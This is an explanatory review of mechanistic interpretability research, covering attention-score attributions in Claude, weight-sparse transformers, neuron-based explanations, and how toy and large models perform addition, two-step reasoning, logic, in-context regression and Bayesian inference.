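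Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. To get this effect, they had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of Claude's heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

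The heads are arranged as in the toy model, except that the later heads responded to broader categories as well as to identical tokens. A prompt that mentions both Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob would show how precisely the later heads distinguish the two. The earlier heads also seemed to respond to meaning, although Kamath and colleagues had not yet studied how position affects them.

On a second prompt, the model's computation was closer to the toy circuit. The prompt contained "Aunt Mary Sue", and the model completed a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features at the current position interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features at "Sue". Features for aunts and uncles contributed separately to the same attention score, so the score combined the toy model's rule with a broader one.

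Heads can match sounds as well as words. A 2026 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that helps with rhymes. While processing "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", and the attention score depended on a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

Attention attributions were also used to study a multiple-choice question in which Claude had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options. The relevant heads attended to option B largely because "correct answer" features were active there, and moving these features to another option changed Claude's answer. This goes further than earlier work on Chinchilla, which located the heads that select the letter. But error nodes still hid much of how Claude had identified 1945 as correct.

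The researchers also studied how Claude answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Claude to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

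The method explains attention scores before the softmax, not the final attention weights. To learn why a head did not attend to other positions, a researcher still has to check the scores there by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into features in a different way and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. Another group, OpenMOSS, has replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse components. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model features, can produce the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller than the leading models.

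### Training a model to be readable

An alternative is to simplify the original model so that it needs no replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training update, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

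Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that had a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%, when every neuron or channel outside the circuit was replaced with its average value. Among models with the same loss on ordinary text, a sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of a standard dense model's.

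The string-closing circuit has only 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. The first neuron's output determines where a later attention head attends, and the second's determines what it copies. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the nine in the circuit account for a sizable part of what they do.

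Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head responds if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should lower this average. Two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence for the circuit than reproducing correct answers on the prompts used to find it.

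One of the circuits closely resembles induction. The model must track whether a variable called `current` began as a set or a string. An early head copies the name `current` into the position of the value that follows it. When the name appears again, a later head matches it with the stored copy and retrieves the value's type. This is the shifted-key arrangement from the two-layer toy model, except that it retrieves a property of the value rather than simply predicting that the same token will follow the name again.

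Not all the circuits are this clear. The description of bracket counting leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. Some concepts in the more complex circuits are still spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making the models wider improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect this kind of model to become as capable as frontier models.

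To learn about ordinary dense models, researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one and connected them with bridges. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. The models were also trained on forward passes that switched from one model to the other partway through, with the goal of giving predictions close to the dense model's.

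Gao and colleagues reported two tests of the bridges on the same four-layer dense model. In one, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. In the other, they changed a signal that separates lines such as `while True`, which end in a colon, from lines such as `return True`, which do not. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

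These tests show that a readable signal in the sparse model corresponds to something that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model computes it with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or bridging to a larger model only for an important type of behaviour such as deception.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication by a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but questioned whether those circuits reflect how the models work. The pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Pruning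 had apparently assembled a new computation from parts of the model.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. If the two people are always of opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The researcher searched for circuits using only opposite-gender pairs, then tested those circuits on same-gender pairs. The largest model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on the same-gender pairs, but many of its circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits followed a rule that the full model could not have been relying on.

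These experiments replaced removed parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which the researcher thought might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the pruning method, so sparse training itself may still make models easier to understand. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to explain single weights, rather than finding circuits for specific tasks, and checks the explanations on new text. This succeeded for 17% to 35% of nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. The result supports the claim that sparse models are easier to understand, but most of their nonzero weights still had no verified explanation.

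### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

The effort these methods require has led some researchers to change their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems it considers important for developing advanced AI safely and measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller tests that stand in for the real problem. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

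The team warns that research driven by curiosity can get lost in detail, though it does not reject such research. It advises researchers to set a time limit and then check what they have learned on a proxy task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a way to work on safety problems in current models. By this standard, an attribution graph is worth making if it solves a problem that a simpler method cannot.

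One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important scientific advances rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. This is a reason to keep doing some basic research, but it doesn't show that reverse engineering will succeed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

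Other researchers think part of the difficulty comes from giving up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a neuron-based circuit-tracing method. Ameisen and colleagues, however, had earlier found that when they set weak neuron activations to zero, the remaining neurons did substantially worse than transcoder features on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. They still thought neurons could produce useful graphs without the expense of training a transcoder.

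*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), released in November by the interpretability company Goodfire, made the strongest case for neurons. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens would fall by about 6%.

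That is a small loss of performance, but the remaining 7.8% probably still amounts to thousands of neurons per token. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 features, although it reproduced the MLPs imperfectly. A fair comparison would have to match the two approaches on how many units are active and how much they worsen the model's predictions.

To find out what each neuron does, the Goodfire researchers then traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They grouped cases where a neuron plays the same role into modes. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. By this definition, a neuron that responds to several topics can still have a single function, so the result does not directly contradict earlier findings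 that neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy because random text is seldom about the topic that activates the neuron. A harder test replaced the neuron's real activations with values predicted from the description. On text that activated the neuron strongly, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

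The descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues argue that these activations have most of the influence on later parts of the model. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and their results come from a single model.

Removing so many activations at once could create another problem. In a comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher who works on splitting up model weights warned that a search can choose removals whose errors cancel out, so the model still gives the right answer even though important parts are gone. The commenter suspected that recent neuron research had this problem but had not checked. The risk seems smaller when researchers remove activations only because they are weak, as Goodfire did, than when they search for removals that preserve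 the answer to a particular task.

Goodfire's evidence is about MLP neurons. Even if every neuron had a short, accurate description, researchers would still need to explain how attention heads select the tokens they attend to, which is the central step in induction.

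## The same task in a toy model and a large one: addition, logic and regression

Models copy tokens mostly with attention heads, and researchers first identified the induction circuit in models without MLPs. Adding two numbers, chaining two facts and fitting a line to data all require a model to compute something new from the prompt. Researchers have studied each task in both toy models and large ones. When both kinds of model give the right answer, they may or may not use the same algorithm.

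### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The model had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

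The trained model represents numbers as angles, as a 12-hour clock represents each hour as 30°. Nine hours is 270° and five hours is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The model stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the two angles. It uses the trigonometric identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

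For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The model then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer scores 1 because the angle is zero. But the hours on either side score 0.87, which is a narrow lead. The model widens the lead by adding up scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. A second clock that moves 150° per hour gives these results for 9 + 5:

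| Candidate answer | Clock with 30° per hour | Clock with 150° per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The correct answer's lead over the next-highest score grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers on a single slow clock, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, so extra clocks matter more. The trained model relied on five clocks, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over the 113 numbers.

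Nanda and colleagues found these five clocks throughout the network. A single clock explained at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. The matrix that converts neurons into logits had only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each clock. Removing those ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability. Removing all frequencies except these five from the logits reduced the already small loss by 70%. The clocks were therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's performance.

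The algorithm also formed before the jump in accuracy. The researchers tracked how well the model did with only the five clocks and found that it improved steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some small transformers solve this task with an algorithm nicknamed "pizza" instead of the clock, and that a model can run several algorithms in parallel. A researcher who finds clock-like angles in a larger model therefore can't assume that its remaining steps match the clock algorithm.

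### Helices in language models

The last digit of a sum wraps around at 10, although ordinary addition itself does not wrap around at 113 or any other number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for clocks in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. When adding two numbers between 0 and 99, the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the problems correctly, respectively.

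In all three models, a nine-part description captured much of how the residual stream represents a number. One part grows in proportion to the number. The other eight are the cosine and sine of the hand's angle on each of four clocks, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 37 has the same position as 7 and 97 on the clock with period 10, and is 37% of the way round the clock with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this description a generalised helix because a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

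A curve can fit a model's internal values even if the model doesn't use it, so the researchers tested the helix by activation patching. For the prompt 12 + 25, for example, they replaced the residual stream at "12" with the helix description of 37 and measured how much the logit of 62 rose. In GPT-J the average rise was 7.2 at the best layer, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the real residual stream for the other number. A general-purpose summary with nine dimensions gave 6.1, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.1. Patching in a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

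They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits for the answer.

This has the same outline as the toy algorithm. The evidence is weakest for the central step, combining the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities but could not isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also explained less of the result in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. They think Llama may use additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are designed differently, with one set of values multiplying another.

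The researchers tested whether numbers could be added as lengths on a line instead of with circles. They used the best straight line through GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99. The line fitted very well (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error in position along a line is enough to change the answer to a neighbouring number, and the circles with shorter periods make neighbours easy to tell apart.

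### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) add, subtract, multiply and divide. In their account, the models use many simple rules, each stored in a few neurons, and no single rule gives the whole answer.

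One neuron in Llama-3-8B, for example, activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer.

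The researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama-3-8B to calculate correctly. They matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule should cover. 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

To check that the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29% from 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons for all the rules relevant to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more, as expected if each answer depends on several rules.

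The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, contrary to their prediction that the model might fail on a problem because too few rules covered it. The neurons on the failed problems gave less total support to the correct answer.

### How far the accounts of addition agree

Most of the measurements in the two studies are compatible. Both found that attention heads carry the numbers to the last position and that MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. A neuron that follows the clock with period 10 is active for sums with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues could classify the same neuron as a rule about remainders. A neuron that follows the clock with period 100 could look like a rule about a range.

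GPT-J's mistakes also fit both accounts. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Both accounts allow such errors, because most of the clocks can't distinguish 62 from 52 or 72, and neither can a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry a digit. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They weren't, so the researchers concluded that the errors more likely came from converting the helix into logits.

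Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to split addition in a similar way. In the attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, one path estimates the sum while a parallel path computes its last digit. If the estimate for 47 + 28 is between 71 and 80 and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 75. A slow clock and a fast clock could supply both, but so could separate rules about ranges and digits. The graphs therefore support a split between size and last digit, but they don't show that Claude rotates angles.

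Researchers disagree about whether the neurons carry out one algorithm together. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do, because the neurons build and read a shared representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of a larger collection of rules. Their evidence covers four operations, while the evidence for the clock algorithm concerns addition. The helix was a worse description than the general-purpose summary when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation. For addition, the toy model's way of representing numbers has carried over well to large models, but it is still a hypothesis that they combine numbers in exactly the same way.

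All these results concern models that read a number such as 62 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it must need further steps to assemble the number.

### Two steps from facts in the prompt

How a model combines facts depends on whether it learned them in training or has just read them. When a prompt says that Ben is the father of Jack and Jack is the father of Luke, an attention head can find "Jack" and "Luke" in the text. But when Claude goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the prompt never mentions Texas, so the model must retrieve the state from its weights.

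In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied inference from facts in the prompt. They trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on sequences containing five two-step chains in mixed order. Each chain was reduced to names, as in "Ben Jack … Jack Luke". The sequence ended with the starting name of one chain, such as "Ben", and the model had to give that chain's final name, "Luke".

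By about 400 training steps, the model had first learned to identify the names at the end of a chain and guess among all five. It added to the logit of each name that came second in a pair and subtracted from the logit of each name that came first. "Jack" appeared in both positions, so the two contributions cancelled, while "Luke" received only the positive one.

After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly and the model used a different method:

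1. In the first layer, the second name in each pair copies the name before it, so that "Jack" stores "Ben" and "Luke" stores "Jack".
2. In the second layer, the final "Ben" attends to the position that stores "Ben" and copies "Jack" from it.
3. In the third layer, the last position searches for the stored "Jack", finds "Luke" and gives that as the answer.

This is the shifted-key arrangement of the induction circuit, with a second look-up added. Skipping the model's MLPs had almost no effect on accuracy. The model needed one more layer for each additional step, although Sanford and colleagues had described a scheme in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training evidently doesn't always find the more efficient solution.

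Guo and colleagues then gave Llama-2-7B similar problems in ordinary sentences, with invented place names and species so that facts from training would not help. Adding one irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer. The model then assigned about equal probability to the endings of the right and wrong chains, as the toy model did in its guessing phase.

The researchers used the toy model to predict how Llama would behave after further training on 1,000 prompts, each with one irrelevant chain. If Llama learned to follow the relevant chain, it should also succeed with more irrelevant chains, but if it learned a trick for telling two chains apart, it might fail. After the training, Llama still gave the correct answer with high probability when the prompt contained five chains.

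The prediction could easily have been wrong, so this is a real test. But the researchers measured Llama's output probabilities and did not look for the toy circuit inside it. Other methods, including the more efficient scheme, would also handle five chains. The original Llama also lacked this ability, so the result shows what the model can learn with extra training. Other models differed even in their behaviour. With several irrelevant chains, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the right answer more than simple guessing would, while OLMo-7B did worse.

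### A logic problem in small and large models

*A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google, examined the internals of the large models in more detail. Each problem consisted of some rules, some facts and a question.

In one problem, the rules were that C is true if A or B is true, and that E is true if D is true. Given that A and D were true and B was false, the model had to say whether C was true.

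The prompt began with a few solved examples, each with a short proof. The model had to begin its own proof with the relevant fact, here "A is true". To choose "A", it had to find the rule about C, look up the facts the rule mentions, and pick the one that determines the answer. Mistral-7B gave correct proofs for about 70% of the problems with "or", and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on a harder set that also included "and".

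The researchers changed only the letter in the question, for example from C to E, and patched values between the two runs. In Gemma-2-9B they identified 13 heads in four groups. When these heads kept their normal values and all the others took values from the altered prompt, 94% of the normal preference for the correct letter remained. They then gave one group at a time its altered values too. In the table, 1 is the full model's normal preference, and −1 is an equally strong preference for the answer to the altered question:

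| Group given altered values | What the group does | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.94 |
| Rule-locating heads | attend from the letter in the question to the rule that ends with it | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving heads | carry this information to the last position | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing heads | attend to the relevant facts | 0.17 |
| Decision heads | attend to the letter that begins the proof | −1.11 |
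| All | | −1.00 |

The circuit therefore needs all four groups. Another experiment swapped the order of the two rules, which changes the position of the right rule but not the answer. If some heads find the rule by its content, patching their keys from the swapped prompt should make them attend to the wrong rule. As expected, the keys with the strongest effect belonged to the rule-locating heads.

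The two prompts differed only in the question, so this search could miss any work the model does the same way whatever the question. The MLPs also kept running throughout. The 94 per cent figure therefore measures how well these heads account for the effect of the question, and the model may need many other components to read the problem.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B had the same four groups of heads, but in Gemma-2-27B some fact-processing heads influenced the output directly instead of through the decision heads. Gemma-2-27B also had heads that responded to whether a rule said "and" or "or".

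The researchers also trained three-layer transformers on the same type of problem, and these worked differently from the large models. They became almost perfectly accurate but mixed the steps together. A simple classifier could already decode part of the answer from the residual stream in the second layer. In Mistral and Gemma, most of the relevant work began only after the model had processed the question, and different heads handled different steps. *A Implies B* reports that the researchers had expected the large models to resemble the small ones.

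The three-layer model of Guo and colleagues is closer to Gemma in this respect, because it also starts from the question and follows one link at a time. Depth alone can't explain why one three-layer model separates the steps and another does not. The tasks also differ, since a chain of names has to be followed link by link, while a logic problem with a few true and false values allows more shortcuts.

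### Regression by attention

Of these tasks, in-context regression has the most exact theoretical algorithm. The prompt lists pairs of numbers x and y that follow a hidden rule, then gives a new x, and the model must predict its y. One way to find the rule is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. It starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

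*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by von Oswald and colleagues, gives weights with which a layer of linear attention performs one such step. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so each value is simply multiplied by its score. For a rule of the form y = wx, with half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, a step of size η from w = 0 gives

w = η Σ_i x_i y_i

prediction for a new x = η Σ_i y_i (x_i x)

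The second line is also a formula for linear attention. The new x is the query, each x_i is a key, and each y_i, multiplied by η, is a value.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the hidden rule is y = 3x, and the new x is 4. With η = 0.1, gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and predicts 1.5 × 4 = 6. In the attention calculation, the scores are 4 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8. The output is 0.1 × (4 × 3 + 8 × 6) = 6, the same prediction as gradient descent.

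The correct answer is 12, so one step covers half the distance. At the same time, the layer subtracts the new rule's prediction from each example's y, leaving 1.5 and 3. A second layer can repeat the calculation on these remainders. It adds 0.1 × (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 3) = 3, which brings the prediction to 9. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained transformers on regression and found that the learned weights matched their construction, after accounting for different matrices that have the same effect. This is unusually strong evidence of a shared algorithm because they compared weights as well as answers. According to *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), von Oswald and colleagues found that models with several layers improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the shape of the error surface. Other work has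 shown that transformers can in principle carry out several standard statistical methods in context, including least squares and ridge regression.

These models differ greatly from a language model in both attention and training. An ordinary softmax head takes a weighted average of its values, so it could not add up contributions from the examples as linear attention does. In the example above, its output would be between 3 and 6 before any rescaling. The toy models are also trained only on regression problems, with the objective of solving them from the prompt.

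*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that models trained explicitly to learn from examples are poor evidence about an ability that emerges from training on ordinary text, and that the hand-built weights have properties that real language models lack.

Shen and colleagues also looked for signs of gradient descent in pretrained models. One test was whether the order of the examples matters. In the calculation above, putting (2, 6) before (1, 3) changes nothing, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Gradient descent that handles one example at a time can depend on the order, but a model that imitates it should depend on the order in a similar way. They found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in how sensitive they were to order.

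One study compared LLaMA-7B's behavior when given examples in its prompt with its behavior after training on those examples by gradient descent. The two did not consistently match on three measures of performance, and the differences varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. This counts against the claim that language models learn from prompts by ordinary gradient descent on the examples. It doesn't rule out a more complicated procedure that resembles gradient descent in some layers or on numerical problems, but such a loose claim would be much harder to test.

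### Why some algorithms carried over better than others

What carried over from the toy models to the large ones depended heavily on training data. The modular addition model could use almost any set of clock speeds, because nothing in its task favoured one over another. Language models learn from text that contains numbers in base 10, and their main clocks have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, all of which divide 100. Both kinds of model represent numbers as angles, but they use different clocks. The toy and large models differed more on regression, since fitting a line seldom helps a model predict ordinary text. Guo and colleagues narrowed this difference by training Llama on the toy task itself, and their prediction then held.

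Architecture affects which solutions are available. The regression construction depends on linear attention, and the clock account fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than GPT-J, which has simpler MLPs. The number of layers may matter for logic, since a three-layer model has little room to give each step its own heads, while Gemma can spread the steps over many layers. None of the comparisons changed only one of these factors, so they don't show how much each contributed.

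The studies also differ in how strongly they tested their accounts. As with Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit, the strongest tests were those that a wrong account could easily have failed. These tests examined errors, such as GPT-J's misses by exactly 10, or used new conditions, such as Llama's prompts with five chains. Shen and colleagues' test was informative for the same reason, since gradient descent implies a definite prediction about the order of examples, and the language models did not match it.

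## Inference under uncertainty: from exact posteriors to language models

Each regression and logic problem had one right answer, but many prompts have several plausible continuations. The best a model can do is give each continuation the right probability. Bayes' rule shows how to calculate it. We start with a probability for every hypothesis (the prior), multiply each by how probable that hypothesis made the evidence, and rescale the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

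Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary text, because nobody can list the hypotheses or their priors. In a toy task, the researcher generates the data and knows both, and so can check the model's probabilities at every position.

### Counting what came next

A Markov chain is a simple source of uncertain sequences. It moves between a fixed set of states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose a chain with states A and B has produced "A B A A B A B A". The tokens after the first four As are B, A, B and B. An induction head at the last A can attend equally to these four tokens and predict B with a probability of 75%. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) studied this form of the circuit in transformers trained on Markov chains. Softmax attention suits this task because it takes averages, although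 averaging was an obstacle in regression.

The correct posterior depends on what the model could know beforehand. If all transition probabilities were equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule adds one to each count, which gives B a probability of 4/6, or 67%. Now suppose there are only two possible chains, equally likely at the outset, and B follows A 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The observed transitions have a likelihood of 0.073 under the first chain and 0.063 under the second, which gives B a probability of about 72%.

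Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, showed that a transformer can learn either kind of inference. They trained two-layer models on a fixed collection of ten-state chains and varied the number of chains:

| Chains in the training data | What the model learns |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 94 | To recognise which training chain it is reading |
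| About 94 to 7,000 | A statistical induction head, which chain recognition later replaces |
| More than about 7,000 | A statistical induction head that stays |

The upper boundary is an extrapolation, and a different method gave about 5,000. Only the induction head works on chains absent from training. Recognition can predict well from a shorter sequence, but only for chains the model has stored.

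Recognition uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last MLP, ψ, combines the average with the current state:

φ = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_(i−1), s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

Replacing φ with the average from a sequence generated by another chain made the model predict according to that chain. Results from simple decoders suggested that φ holds the posterior over the stored chains rather than the transition frequencies.

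The lower boundary depends on which circuit develops faster. Slowing the growth of the induction circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed for it to dominate. Giving the model the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised that number about tenfold. With enough dimensions in φ and enough variety in the data, the task recognition head could also predict unfamiliar chains, so good predictions on new sequences do not prove that a model uses an induction head.

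Gibson and colleagues also explained why the induction circuit starts to form. Before it forms, the model does little more than average over the whole sequence. In randomly chosen chains, a state is slightly more likely than average to return two steps later, and this weak correlation pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state. Another weak correlation favours matching in the second layer. Both move the weights towards the induction circuit, and once the weights are large enough, the loss drops suddenly. For sequences of length N scored only on the last prediction, the theory predicts that the time to the drop grows as N / log N. Simplified transformers matched this prediction, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory does not cover.

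### Beliefs as points in space

In a hidden Markov model the observer never sees the state itself, only a symbol whose probability depends on it. Suppose a machine has two hidden modes and stays in the same mode 90% of the time. It prints "x" 80% of the time in mode 1 and 20% of the time in mode 2, and otherwise prints "y". The belief is the posterior over modes, and each new symbol updates it:

new belief in s ∝ P(symbol | s) × Σ_r P(s | r) × old belief in r

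If both modes are equally likely at first, an "x" raises the belief in mode 1 to 80%. Because the machine may switch modes before the next symbol, the belief then falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Another "x" raises it to 92%, while a "y" lowers it to 42%.

A belief over three modes is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one mode. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map could recover these points from the residual stream of small transformers. The points contain more information than the next prediction requires. Two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for the symbol after it, and a vector that held only the next prediction could not distinguish them. Researchers would still need an intervention, such as swapping φ between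 chains, to show that later layers use the belief.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built a set of tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each has a posterior that can be calculated exactly and far too many possible rules to memorise. They mainly compared entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

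An even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has 0.

In the bijection task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some pairs and must predict the output for an input it has not seen. After three pairs, the 17 remaining outputs are equally likely, so the entropy is log₂(17), or about 4.09 bits. The entropy falls from log₂(20), or about 4.32 bits, before the first pair to 1 bit when two outputs remain.

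A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the correct entropy on average. Equal entropy does not guarantee equal predictions, since a model could spread its probability evenly over the wrong 17 outputs, but the full distributions also nearly matched. The model could not have memorised all of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings. It also does not have to weigh them one by one, because crossing off the outputs already used gives the exact posterior. The task therefore tests elimination more than Bayesian inference in general.

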